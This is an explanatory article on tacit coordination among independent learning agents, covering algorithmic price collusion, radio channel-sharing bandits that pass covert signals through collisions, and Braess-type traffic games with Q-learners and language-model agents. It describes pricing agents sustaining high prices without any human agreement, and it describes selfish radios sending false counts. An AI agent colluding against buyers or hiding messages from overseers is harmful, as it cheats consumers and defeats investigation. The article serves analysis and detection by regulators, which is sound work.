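# Tacit coordination among independent learning agents, and how it could be proved

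## What is tacit coordination, and why is it hard to prove?

Tacit coordination is a joint pattern of behaviour that several decision-makers reach without exchanging messages or agreeing to anything. Radios on a shared band can end up on different channels, drivers can spread out over different roads, and competing shops can keep their prices above the level that competition would produce. When competitors gain in this way at their customers' expense, economists call it tacit collusion, which they have studied for decades in markets with only a few firms. Interest has widened because companies now leave many such choices to learning software, which adjusts its behaviour by trial and error and can arrive at a pattern that no person planned. *AI and collusion* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, lists both cartels that use software to carry out a deal and systems that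 learn to coordinate without any human intent to collude.

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) imagines two online shops that sell the same line of books. Each manager buys a program that experiments with pricing rules and keeps the ones that earn more. Neither knows that the other has bought one. Profits dip a little at first, but then prices at both shops rise and level off. Both managers are delighted and keep the program.

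An investigator looking into the two shops could collect the price histories, the invoices for the software, and each manager's instruction to it, which was to maximise profit. There would be no emails or records of meetings to collect, because there were no emails or meetings. The price rise may also have an ordinary explanation. In Harrington's example, petrol stations that all buy at the same wholesale price raise their prices at about the same time when crude oil gets more expensive, without coordinating. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case involving selling agents on an online marketplace, and concludes that a search of seller-to-seller messages would miss the collusion and that it would be hard to establish afterwards.

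### A market small enough to compute

A toy market shows what else the investigator might look for. Its demand curve comes from *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024), with round numbers substituted. Two shops have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2p + q units a day, where p is its own price and q is its rival's. If the rival charges 6, the shop's best response, the price that earns it the most now given the rival's price, is 4.50, which brings in 40.5 a day. The rival's best response to 4.50 is about 4.13, and the best response to that is about 4.03. If the shops keep responding in turn, their prices approach 4, which is the best response to itself. A set of choices in which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone is a Nash equilibrium, and in this one each shop earns 32 a day. A single owner of both shops would charge 6 in each and earn 36 a day from each.

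Now let the shops choose only between 4 and 6. One shop's daily profit is then:

| | Rival charges 4 | Rival charges 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop charges 4** | 32 | 40 |
| **Shop charges 6** | 24 | 36 |

On any single day, a shop earns more by charging 4 than 6, whatever its rival does. But the shops meet again tomorrow, so they are playing a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice over and over and each can base today's price on yesterday's prices. Suppose a shop values tomorrow's money at 95% of today's, and its rival charges 6 as long as both have always charged 6, but charges 4 forever after any cut. Staying at 6 earns the shop 36 a day, which is worth 36/(1 − 0.95) = 720. Cutting to 4 earns 40 today and 32 on every later day, which is worth only 648, so the shop does better by staying at 6. If the rival instead charged 6 whatever happened, a shop that cut to 4 and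 stayed there would earn 40 every day, which is worth 800.

As long as nobody cuts prices, these two rivals produce the same price chart, a flat line at 6. This is a large part of why tacit coordination is hard to prove.

A rival's price drop after a cut does not prove coordination either, because a shop that only ever best-responds would also lower its price. In this market, such a shop lowers its price by a quarter of its rival's cut if it can set any price. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, put the share between 0.29 and 0.44 in the pricing game that most experiments use. Punishment is a reaction that goes beyond this best response and makes the cut unprofitable.

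### How an independent learner adjusts

An independent learner is an agent that adjusts its behaviour from its own experience and reward, with no channel for messages to the others. The standard specimen in pricing research is Q-learning, which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used for the experiments that started much of the present debate. A Q-learner keeps a table with one running estimate, Q(s,a), of the long-run value of taking action a in state s. In the two-price market the state can be yesterday's pair of prices. That gives four states and two actions, so eight estimates. After each day the agent revises one of them:

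Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α (r + δ max Q(s′,a′))

Here r is the profit the agent just earned, and s′ is its new state. The term max Q(s′,a′) is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in that state. The discount factor δ (0.95 above) is the weight on future profits. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the new experience gets relative to the old estimate.

Suppose α = 0.15, both shops charged 6 yesterday, and the agent's estimate for a cut to 4 is 700. It tries the cut and earns 40. Its best estimate in the next state is 640, the value of earning 32 a day forever. The new estimate for the cut is 0.85 × 700 + 0.15 × (40 + 0.95 × 640) = 595 + 97.2 = 692.2. Against a rival that punishes a cut permanently, further trials would move the estimate towards 648, below the 720 for keeping the price at 6. The rule contains no representation of a threat or even a rival,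 and the cost of retaliation enters only through the value of the next state.

A Q-learning agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimated value, occasionally picks one at random, and updates only the estimate for the action it took. If it rarely tries a price cut, its estimate of what a cut is worth stays close to its starting value, even if that value is wrong. The rival's prices enter the learning rule only as part of the state, like any other fact about the environment. A single Q-learner in a stable environment will, under known conditions, find the best policy, but Calvano and colleagues point out that this guarantee doesn't extend to two, because each keeps changing the environment in which the other learns. They may settle on competitive prices, high prices or a cycle, and a researcher has to run them to find out which.

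Another way to judge a learner is by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned, in hindsight, with a different rule for choosing its actions. A shop that charged 6 for a hundred days against a rival at 6 took in 3,600. It would have taken in 4,050 at 4.50, so its regret is 450. Calibrated regret uses a separate comparison for each price the shop charged, one for the days when it charged 6 and another for the days when it charged 5. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* explains the idea with rock-paper-scissors, where a player asks whether paper would have done better every time he threw scissors.

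The hindsight sum, though, holds the rival's prices fixed. A rival that punishes cuts would not have stayed at 6 for a hundred days while the shop undercut it, so the 450 was never available. A member of a well-enforced cartel therefore shows high regret while earning high profits. This combination makes regret interesting to a regulator, and *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) builds a test on it that needs market data but no confession.

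### Measuring how high is high

Researchers usually report where a market has ended up on a profit index:

(π − π_Nash) / (π_monopoly − π_Nash)

Here π is a seller's average profit, π_Nash is its profit in the competitive equilibrium, and π_monopoly is its profit under a monopoly or a perfect cartel. An index of 0 means competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. If both shops in the toy market charge 5, each sells 7 units and earns 35, and the index is (35 − 32)/(36 − 32) = 0.75.

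A price of 5 is only halfway from 4 to 6, yet it yields three-quarters of the extra profit, because profit flattens out near the monopoly price. Some studies index prices instead of profits, so their figures are not interchangeable with these. The profit index can also fall below 0 when prices are far too high. Two shops that both charge 9 earn 27 each and score −1.25, even though their customers pay more than a profit-maximizing cartel would charge. Tran and Yu found this with a small language model that had no training in pricing. It priced far above the monopoly level and scored −1.69.

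Computing the index requires knowing the competitive profit. A researcher running a simulation can derive it with a line of algebra, but an investigator in a real market has to estimate it from costs and demand, and the sellers will dispute the estimate.

### Outcome, strategy, agreement

Harrington describes the usual history of a cartel as a causal chain. Firms communicate, which leads them to share a strategy that rewards high prices and punishes price cuts, and this strategy leads to high prices. In a classic cartel all of these occur together, which is perhaps why people confuse three separate facts: the outcome (prices are high), the strategy (a rival would punish a price cut), and the agreement (someone consented).

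Prices can be high even when no seller has a strategy of punishing rivals. Harrington gives the example of a government price floor. In a model by Cho and Williams, two sellers care only about today's profit, never communicate and cannot punish each other. Each keeps estimating how the other's price moves with its own. Occasionally, the two prices happen to rise together for a while. Each seller then estimates that the other will follow an increase, so both raise prices further, nearly to the cartel level, until random shocks bring them back down. The resulting price history resembles that of a cartel with occasional price wars.

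A punishing strategy doesn't need an agreement either. The rule "charge 6 until anyone cuts, then 4" fits in a few lines of code, and two programs could each arrive at it separately. Among people, the textbook case is a pair of petrol stations that can see each other's prices and change their own at once. Green, Marshall and Marx (2013), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, accept that such a pair might hold the monopoly price without communicating, but they think it rare, because starting a scheme is a different problem from running one. Folk theorems show that sufficiently patient sellers can sustain the monopoly price in equilibrium. They don't explain how the sellers would come to choose that equilibrium over the many others, which usually requires someone to talk. Canadian investigators found that the petrol retailers they looked into had been phoning each other. Whether sellers need to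 talk is an open question again for learning agents, because a long period of trial and error might replace the initial conversation.

Sellers can also have an agreement, or a strategy for keeping prices high, without having high prices. They may agree on a price and then secretly undercut each other. Two agents that both follow the unforgiving rule have the strategy, but after one accidental price cut they will charge 4 for ever.

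Economists and lawyers use the word "tacit" differently. If firms talk once to set up a scheme and then run it in silence, economists call this explicit collusion, while a lawyer may call it a tacit agreement, according to Green and colleagues. Lawyers use "tacit coordination" for what economists call tacit collusion, which involves no communication at any stage. Agents that hide signals to each other in ordinary-looking text are communicating, so they pose a different problem.

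Researchers disagree about whether "collusion" should describe the agents' strategy or the outcome. Harrington reserves the word for the strategy, and Calvano and colleagues follow him, partly because a firm would soon discard an algorithm that grossly failed to optimise. Others use it for the outcome. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) does this, and quotes an argument by Abada and colleagues that high prices hurt consumers whatever rule or learning process produced them. That seems right about harm. The argument about discarded algorithms looks weaker, since a manager whose profit has risen from 32 to 36 has little reason to suspect that a different price would earn even more. But the strategy matters for the remedy. Tran and Yu observe that a cartel held together by punishment calls for different treatment from prices that stay high because agents misread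 their market.

Courts mostly look for an agreement, and the two bookshops never made one. Their prices are visible but can have innocent explanations. Their strategy is how each would respond if the other cut its price, which investigators can't observe while prices hold steady. With human managers the inquiry tends to end there because, as Harrington says, nobody can get inside their heads. With software, investigators can at least run experiments if they can get a copy.

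### Coordination can help or harm

Coordination is not bad in itself. Suppose two radios share a band with two channels. Both messages get through if the radios use different channels, and both are lost if they use the same one. Once the radios are on different channels, neither gains by switching, so the coordinated outcome is a Nash equilibrium of a single round. It needs no punishment to sustain it, and it harms no outsider. By contrast, each shop could gain on any given day by cutting its price below 6, so that price lasts only if something deters the cut or keeps the shop from discovering that it is profitable. Buyers also bear the cost of the higher price.

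Sometimes a lack of coordination causes the harm. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a daily allowance of credits for an online service. Each agent uses the credits freely because holding back alone achieves nothing. The allowance runs out well before the reset, which stalls every agent, including those that used little. An overseer would want these agents to learn to hold back together, though the same restraint between two competing shops would be grounds for an investigation.

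## How do radios learn to share channels without sending messages?

The two radios in the last section had equally good channels, so they only had to end up on different ones. Usually some channels work better than others, nobody knows in advance which, and a radio learns about a channel only by transmitting on it. Boursier and Perchet (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits*, trace most research on this problem to cognitive radio, meaning devices that adapt their transmissions to the radio activity they detect. Licence holders leave much of their spectrum idle, and other devices could use the gaps. Cheap sensors on an unlicensed band also have to choose channels. Negotiating over channels would use time and battery power on any of these devices.

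The standard model is the multiplayer bandit, named after the slot machine. M radios face K channels, with M no larger than K, and in every round each radio picks one channel. A radio alone on channel k gets a reward between 0 and 1 that averages μ_k, for instance the chance that its transmission gets through. Radios that pick the same channel all get 0. Regret has a collective meaning here: it is the group's shortfall against the best joint assignment, which puts the M radios on the M best channels from the first round. Over T rounds,

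R(T) = T (μ_(1) + … + μ_(M)) − (expected total reward of all radios)

where μ_(1) is the quality of the best channel, μ_(2) that of the second best, and so on. With two radios and channels of quality 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the best assignment earns 1.7 a round. A round in which both radios choose the best channel earns nothing and adds 1.7 to the regret.

Each radio could ignore the others and run a good single-player learning rule. According to the survey, this does well on average in simulations, but in some runs the losses keep growing in proportion to T. Radios can get stuck, for example, if two of them have identical records and use the same deterministic rule. They pick the same channel and both get nothing, so their records stay identical and they pick the same channel again.

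Learning to share channels also depends on what a radio can detect when a transmission fails. With collision sensing, it observes whether another radio was on its channel. Without it, the radio observes only its own reward, and a zero may mean a collision or just a bad channel. Cheap sensors often lack collision sensing, since they receive only an acknowledgement or silence.

### Musical Chairs

*Multi-Player Bandits* (Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak, 2015) gives the simplest solution for radios that can sense collisions. For a fixed number of rounds, every radio picks channels at random, averages the rewards it gets on each, and counts its collisions. It can work out the number of radios, M, from this count, because when all of them choose at random among K channels, each avoids a collision with probability (1 − 1/K)^(M−1). With ten channels, a radio that collides in 19% of rounds can infer that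 there are three radios, since 0.9² = 0.81.

Each radio then lists the M best channels and picks one at random. If it collides, it picks again in the next round. The first time it doesn't collide, it stays on that channel for good. Suppose A and B both pick channel 2 while C picks channel 1 and stays there. In the next round, A tries channel 1 and collides with C, while B finds channel 3 empty and keeps it. A keeps picking until it lands on channel 2.

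Settling on channels adds little regret. Rosenski and colleagues bound the expected amount by 2e²M² for M radios, which is about 133 for three radios, however long they go on transmitting. The learning phase adds far more, because the radios choose channels at random throughout it. With ten channels, a quality gap of just over 0.1 between the third and fourth best, and a 5% allowed chance of failure, their formula gives a learning phase of about 144,000 rounds. The guarantee also requires every radio to run the algorithm.

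### Sending the number 5 by collision

*SIC-MMAB* (Boursier and Perchet, 2018) refuted two published proofs that M radios must have at least M times the regret of a central controller if they don't communicate. Researchers had accepted this limit for some years, but the paper constructed an algorithm that did better. Both proofs left out the information that a collision carries, which can reduce regret in the long run by more than the lost transmissions add to it.

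SIC-MMAB (SIC stands for "synchronisation involves communication") starts with Musical Chairs over all K channels, which gives every radio its own channel. The radios then need an order, so a radio on channel k waits for 2k rounds and then moves up one channel per round. Its rank is one more than the number of collisions it had while waiting. Suppose there are eight channels and three radios, on channels 2, 5 and 7. The radio from channel 2 starts moving after round 4 and collides with the radio on channel 5 in round 7 and the one on channel 7 in round 9. The radio from channel 5 starts after round 10 and collides with the one on channel 7 in round 12. Each radio has now counted two collisions, so each can work out that there are three radios. They had zero, one and two collisions while waiting, so their ranks are 1, 2 and 3.

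The radios then explore by hopping through the channels in the same order, each starting at a different place according to its rank, so they never collide. In the p-th exploration phase, each radio tries every channel 2^p times.

After each phase the radios pool their results. A fixed timetable determines who sends, who receives and which channel the number is about. The receiver stays on its own channel. To send a 1, the sender moves onto the receiver's channel and causes a collision. To send a 0, it stays on its own. Suppose radio 1 has counted five successes on some channel, and the timetable has it sending this count to radio 2. In binary, 5 is 101, and the algorithm sends the lowest digit first:

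| Round | Radio 1 | Radio 2 observes | Radio 2's running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves to radio 2's channel | collision | 1 |
| 2 | stays on its own channel | no collision | 1 |
| 3 | moves to radio 2's channel | collision | 1 + 4 = 5 |

Once every radio has sent its counts, they all have the same pooled data. They apply the same rule to it, which drops channels clearly outside the best M and uses rank to assign those clearly inside. Each phase is twice as long as the last, but the counts grow by only one binary digit, so signalling takes up a shrinking share of the time.

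Up to constant factors, the regret of a central controller and that of SIC-MMAB compare as follows:

Central controller: Σ_{k>M} log T / (μ_(M) − μ_(k))

SIC-MMAB: the same sum + KM log T + KM³ log²(log T / Δ²)

The sum runs over the channels that are not among the best M, and Δ is the gap in quality between the M-th best channel and the next. The second term comes from ranking the radios and the third from signalling. The sum no longer has the factor M that the earlier proofs put in front of it. The signalling term hardly grows with time, but it grows with the cube of the number of radios. For 50 radios, M³ is 125,000, while the logarithm of a million rounds is about 14.

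The algorithm needs every radio to start in the same round, keep time with the others and run the same program. Boursier and Perchet themselves call the common start unrealistic. They conclude that assuming synchronisation is basically equivalent to allowing communication, and that researchers should drop the assumption unless they also mean to allow communication.

### Coordinating without signals

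Lugosi and Mehrabian (2018), in *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information*, studied radios that observe only their own rewards and never signal. The radios again start by choosing channels at random. Each divides its average reward on a channel by (1 − 1/K)^(M−1) to correct for the collisions it can't observe. Once the M best channels stand out clearly enough, a radio keeps choosing at random for another 24 times as long, because settling early would make its channel seem worse to slower radios and spoil their corrections. Finally, the radios play Musical Chairs, treating any positive reward as a sign that a channel is free. The method requires each radio to know M and T from the start, and its regret grows with 1/Δ², while the central controller's grows with 1/Δ. For a gap Δ of 0.01, these factors are 10,000 and 100.

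*Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit* (Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke, 2020) gives a strategy that, with high probability, avoids collisions altogether. Each radio uses its own estimates of all the channels' quality to look up its channel in a map made beforehand. Two radios' estimates differ slightly, so the map must prevent collisions even when those estimates fall on opposite sides of a border.

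Suppose radios A and B share three channels, and of the two channels that look best, A takes the lower-numbered one and B takes the higher. If A's estimates favour channels 2 and 3 while B's favour 1 and 2, both radios go to channel 2. They can prevent this collision by setting aside a strip of estimates between those two cases, in which A takes 1 and B takes 3, but this leaves channel 2 empty where it is the best channel. The radios therefore place such strips using a shared random source (Bubeck and colleagues suggest the weather), so that the true qualities rarely fall inside one.

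Radios that can't observe collisions can still signal with them. In *Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits with Collision-Dependent Reward Distributions* (2021), Shi and Shen treat collisions that only weaken a transmission as a noisy communication link and use error-correcting codes to send bits over it. Gan (2026), in *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness*, showed that signalling works even when an adversary can set any channel's reward to zero for any length of time. The sender computes a random yes-or-no check on its message and either joins the receiver's channel or stays off it, depending on the answer. The receiver learns nothing from a zero reward, but a positive reward proves that the sender stayed off, which gives the receiver one equation about the message. With enough equations, the receiver can work out the message.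 The adversary can delay this by blocking channels, but the delay adds little regret because even the best assignment would have earned little on blocked channels.

Bubeck, Li, Peres and Sellke conjectured in *Non-Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) that regret in this setting must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3). With Gan's method, it grows as √T, ignoring logarithms. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, before constants.

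| Method | A radio observes | Supplied beforehand | Regret, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIC-MMAB | rewards and collisions | common start, shared program, T | central controller's + KM log T + signalling |
| Lugosi and Mehrabian | rewards | shared program, M and T | MK log T / Δ² |
| Bubeck and colleagues | rewards | shared map and random source | MK^5.5 √(T log T) |
| Gan | rewards | labels, clock, public table, M and T | M^1.5 √(KT) log²(KMT) |

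The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the last two bounds hold however small the gap is, and Gan's also covers channels whose quality changes arbitrarily. With ten channels, K^5.5 is already about 316,000.

### Installed protocols and learned habits

In all these methods the radios learn which channels are good, but they don't learn to coordinate, because a designer has already programmed the coordination into every radio. A radio that served only its own operator would not follow most of these programs.

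*Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2020) describes how a selfish radio could cheat. It could send false counts that make the best channel look bad, then keep that channel for itself. It could also corrupt other radios' counts without getting caught, since a collision doesn't reveal who caused it. In Musical Chairs, it could rig the draw. Part of the remedy is to have the radios take turns on the good channels, so that there is less to gain from cheating. Where radios observe collisions, they also punish cheating, much as the unforgiving shop did in the last section.

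When radios observe only their own rewards, no program both performs well and resists a selfish radio. Suppose one radio permanently occupies the best channel. The others get only zeros there, exactly as they would if the channel were dead and there were one radio fewer. A program that performs well when a channel is dead has to abandon that channel, so it also leaves the best channel to the selfish radio.

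Elliott, Metcalf and Habibi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing*, trained self-interested radars that had separate learning processes and no means of communication. They used five test environments, four built from recordings made in two campus buildings and one fully simulated. In one run, radars using three different learning algorithms on the same band all learned to avoid each other's transmissions. Mixed trios earned the highest average reward in two of the five environments, by small margins, so radars don't all need the same algorithm to share a band.

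The radars may have learned to share channels because they had a common reward. Every radar lost points for intruding on frequencies that another had claimed first, and a smaller amount for listening where another was active. The recorded signals could not react to the radars, as live users would. When only one radar shared the band with its other users, a simple rule of taking the widest free gap outscored every learning algorithm.

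In *Fair Dynamic Spectrum Access via Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Botelho and colleagues (2025) gave their simulated radios less information. Each radio observes only whether its own transmissions succeed. Two radios can share a single band by transmitting in alternate slots. To help them find this pattern, the designers included a time-slot counter in each radio's input and rewarded it for staying silent if it had transmitted recently. On a standard fairness index, the radios scored up to 89% higher than a common baseline, and 48% higher on average. The designers didn't specify a protocol, but they did reward restraint, so this is weak evidence about agents that pursue only their own gain, such as a pricing agent that maximises profit and gets no bonus for holding back.

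There is less evidence from live networks. The survey describes a test in Rennes, where a device in a network for low-power sensors used a bandit algorithm to choose among three channels. Within 129 transmissions, its success rate was twice that of devices choosing at random. The test shows one device adapting to a busy band, but not several learners adapting to one another. In the DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency, radios shared a band, but Zhang and colleagues note that the rules let them tell each other their planned transmissions. Boursier and Perchet judge in their survey that signalling by collision requires far more communication than real networks could support.

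### What counts as a message

Radios running SIC-MMAB communicate through their choice of channels. They have no messaging channel, and an investigator who searched the data they transmitted would find nothing addressed from one to another. But radio 1 did send radio 2 the number 5, and the log of channel choices records it in a form that only someone who knows the timetable can read. Explicit messages and collisions are interchangeable in the mathematics. *Non-Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* starts its proof with two players who can exchange messages instantly, then replaces the messages with collisions.

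A radio can learn from what others do for their own reasons, without any of them sending a message. In Musical Chairs, a radio works out the number of others from its collisions, but no radio collides in order to convey that number. In *Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (2025), radios detect that another has left because its old channel starts working again, which takes up to about 15,800 tries over a horizon of a million rounds. In SIC-MMAB, by contrast, the sender abandons a working channel and loses a transmission, which makes sense only because the receiver decodes the collision. An investigator looking for messages could therefore reasonably look for actions that would only be a loss unless another radio decoded them. Access to the program makes messages easier to find, since SIC-MMAB has separate routines for sending and receiving.

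The radios in Bubeck and colleagues' scheme send no signals, so a search for messages would find none. They almost never collide because someone gave them all the same map before they started. Standard setup assumptions can also involve communication. Magesh and Veeravalli (2019), in *Decentralized Heterogeneous Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Zero Rewards on Collisions*, forbid their radios to communicate but assume a common clock and unique labels, which they suggest a phone company could supply over a side channel. Evidence that no messages passed during play therefore doesn't show what the designers arranged beforehand.

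Prices are visible actions too, and a price can take many more values than a collision, which either happens or doesn't. Sellers could put a code in the last digits of their prices, as bidders in some spectrum auctions did with their bids. But in every case of signalling described here, a person designed the code.

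## Do independent learners route traffic better than selfish choice predicts?

Traffic research includes learners that get no bonus for holding back, unlike the trained radios in the last section. In a congestion game, each player picks a route, and a route gets slower as more players use it. A researcher can reward each driver based only on its own travel time and compare the result with the equilibrium that selfish choice predicts.

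The best-known congestion game is the Braess paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) uses a version with a hundred drivers and two ordinary routes, "up" and "down". Each route has one wide road and one narrow one. A wide road always takes 1 unit of time. The time on a narrow road equals the share of drivers using it, so it takes 0.5 units if half of them do. When the drivers split evenly between the routes, each journey takes 1.5 units.

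Now a link with zero travel time opens between the two narrow roads. The new "cross" route uses both narrow roads and neither wide one. The first driver to switch to it takes only 1.01, so others follow. When all hundred drivers cross, each narrow road takes 1 and every trip takes 2. No driver gains by switching back, because the up and down routes now also take 2. This is the Nash equilibrium, and every trip takes a third longer than under the even split.

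If u and d are the shares of drivers on up and down, the travel times are:

| Route | Travel time |
|---|---|
| Up | 2 − d |
| Down | 2 − u |
| Cross | 2 − (u + d) |

Cross is never slower than the other routes, whatever other drivers do, much as a price of 4 always earned a shop more on any single day. But the link adds little to the average travel time until many drivers use it. If a share c of the drivers cross and the rest split evenly, the average time is 1.5 + c²/2, which is only 1.625 when half of them cross.

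One remedy is to change the agents' goals, which Carissimo and colleagues' experiment did not do. In *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, Tumer and Wolpert (1999) gave learning network routers private goals designed to serve the whole network. These routers almost always avoided the paradox, while routers that always took the shortest path had costs up to 32% higher. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that vehicles reach the best joint outcome sooner if their reward includes their effect on others.

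### Cycles from out-of-date estimates

These drivers are simpler Q-learners than the pricing agent in the first section. Each stores one estimate of the travel time for each route (up, down and cross). It takes the route with the lowest estimate, except in 1% of rounds, when it picks at random. It then moves its estimate for the route it took a fraction α (the learning rate) of the way towards the travel time it measured.

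The rule has no state and never observes another driver, so a driver can't make today's route depend on what another driver did yesterday. Carissimo and colleagues ran each setting forty times, for 100,000 rounds each. The average travel time kept dropping suddenly from near 2 towards 1.5 and then climbing gradually back, without settling at either value.

The cycle arises because a driver updates only its estimate for the route it takes, so its other two estimates go out of date. Suppose α is 0.6 and the drivers have just split evenly between up and down. A typical driver has 1.50 stored for its own route and about 2.00 for cross, left over from when the link was crowded. Cross would now take 1.01, but no driver's estimate reflects that. Random exploration puts one of the hundred drivers on cross about every three rounds. That driver's estimate for cross falls to 0.4 × 2.00 + 0.6 × 1.01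 = 1.41, which is below 1.50, so the driver keeps taking cross.

Other drivers find the link in the same way, a few at a time, and the narrow roads fill up. Once half the drivers take the cross route, it takes 1.50 and the ordinary routes each take 1.75. A driver that switches away from the up route at this point keeps 1.75 as its estimate for that route, even as the actual travel time rises towards 2.

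Eventually cross takes nearly 2 as well. All the drivers on it measure the same travel time, so their estimates for cross rise almost together. Many of these estimates pass the older, lower estimates for up and down at about the same time, and those drivers all switch back. A driver that went back alone would find up as slow as cross, but when many go back at once, the ordinary routes get faster. Their estimates for cross stay near 2, which keeps them off the link until exploration starts the next climb.

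Real runs are messier than this, and Carissimo and colleagues see no straightforward way to write the dynamics as a system of equations. They could, however, switch the mechanism off in a variant where drivers also received the travel times of the routes they hadn't taken. When drivers updated all three estimates equally fast, the cycles disappeared. Faster updating of the estimates for untaken routes made the average journey longer. Each driver still gained by using the extra information, although the population did better without it.

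Average travel times also depended on the learning rate α. They were lowest for rates between 0.6 and 0.8 and tended to rise when learning was slower. At 0.7 the cycles were short, while at 0.01 they were long, with flat stretches near the equilibrium. The same trend appeared when every driver started out on cross, so the drivers didn't need a favorable start to escape the equilibrium.

### If each designer picks its own settings

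In those runs, all hundred drivers had the same learning rate. Suppose instead that each driver has its own designer, who picks the rate that minimises that driver's average travel time. If everyone else uses 0.6, which is about the best rate for all drivers to share, a designer does best with a rate of about 0.01. Fast learners keep changing routes, which makes travel times noisy, and a slow learner averages out the noise. If everyone else learns slowly, a faster rate of about 0.5 does better because the driver can respond to the cycle sooner than the rest.

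This game between designers therefore has no Nash equilibrium in which they all choose the same learning rate. Carissimo and colleagues found the same for the exploration rate. They conclude that the designers would end up with a mixture of settings, which would do little or no better than everyone crossing.

The evidence for the second part of that conclusion is weaker. The experiments changed one driver's setting at a time, while the other drivers either shared a setting or had settings spread around a common average. They show that self-interested designers would abandon 0.6, but not how much of the gain would remain after they moved to other settings.

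Researchers have also applied this kind of game to pricing. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) simulated every pairing of 1,000 possible settings for two Q-learning sellers. Settings that were best responses to each other led to prices only slightly above the competitive level, and highly collusive outcomes required choosing the settings jointly. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), prices always end up competitive, but the learning rates affect how much the sellers earn before then. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), however, designers choose a pretrained pricing policy as well as a learning rate, and one equilibrium sustains collusion at around 40% on the paper's index, so self-interest among designers does not reliably prevent high prices.

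### Who gains and who loses

Commuters also differ in how fast they adapt. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) simulated 200 Q-learners on a Braess network with the same costs per driver as before. Half of them started from one place and half from another. When everyone learned at the same rate, the population settled between the even split and the equilibrium, and neither group had a lasting advantage.

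The experimenters then kept the average learning rate at 0.2 but let one group learn up to five times faster than the other, with rates of about 0.33 and 0.07 at the extreme. The faster group had shorter journeys throughout, even after the system settled. Total travel time hardly changed. This suggests that a mixture of settings needn't destroy the gain, though the experimenters, not designers, chose these mixtures.

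In the game between designers, by contrast, a slow learner did best among fast ones. One possible reason for the difference is that exploration fades out in Michailidis and colleagues' runs, which leaves less noise for a slow learner to average out. Their slow learners also made up half the population, whereas the game between designers had only one driver who learned at a different rate from the rest.

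The same researchers modelled three versions of the Amsterdam metro: the network before the North–South line opened, the present network with that line, and one with a hypothetical further link. In all three, the equilibrium already has the lowest possible total travel time, so learning cannot reduce it. With equal learning rates, the commuters eventually reached that total. With very unequal rates, they took thousands of steps longer to reach it in the first two versions, and sometimes never reached it with the hypothetical link. On the present network, when commuters from the east learned faster than those from the west, the western commuters ended up with longer journeys than at equilibrium.

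Learning can do far worse than this. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proved that in very large populations, standard learning rules can become chaotic if they respond strongly to delays. If delays grow with the p-th power of traffic, the average delay can then reach 2^p times the optimum. Two identical roads show how a factor of 2^p can arise. If all drivers switch each day to the road that was empty the day before, everyone has a delay of 1, whereas an even split would give a delay of (1/2)^p. For p = 4, the drivers who switch together are delayed 16 times as long as they would be with an even split.

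The drivers overshoot in both networks. This helps in the Braess network because it moves them away from a bad equilibrium, but it only makes journeys longer on the two identical roads, where the equilibrium is the even split.

### Language models choosing a road

Language-model agents choose a route by reading a description of past rounds rather than by updating a table of estimates. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), forty of them chose between two roads each day for 20 days. On the first day, all took the road that was faster when empty. Some then switched, and the split settled once both roads took equally long, as the equilibrium predicts. The set-up included a tendency to stick with a familiar route, which probably helped prevent herding.

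Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, tested a Braess game. Eighteen copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has long since superseded, chose routes for 40 rounds. Without the connecting bridge, the equilibrium cost is 300 per agent. With it, all eighteen should take the bridge and pay 360. The researchers varied only how each agent's prompt presented the history:

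| History shown, or comparison | Average number out of 18 on the bridge |
|---|---|
| Full transcript, everyone's choices, own payoffs | 4.74 |
| Summary, everyone's choices, own payoffs | 10.88 |
| Full transcript, own choices, own regret | 17.52 |
| Summary, own choices, own regret | 17.71 |
| Human subjects in an earlier experiment | 14.82 |
| Equilibrium | 18 |

With the bridge open, agents generally earned more when they got full transcripts than when they got summaries, but they weren't better at coordinating. In the game without the bridge, agents with transcripts also averaged about nine per road, an even split. In a typical round, though, only about 15% of them were on the emptier road. Goodyear and colleagues thought, from reading the agents' written reasoning, that agents with full transcripts often considered only the previous round, but they call this evidence anecdotal. Poorer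 play may therefore have produced the higher earnings in the Braess game, and changing the format of the history was enough to remove that advantage.

### A good outcome without a strategy

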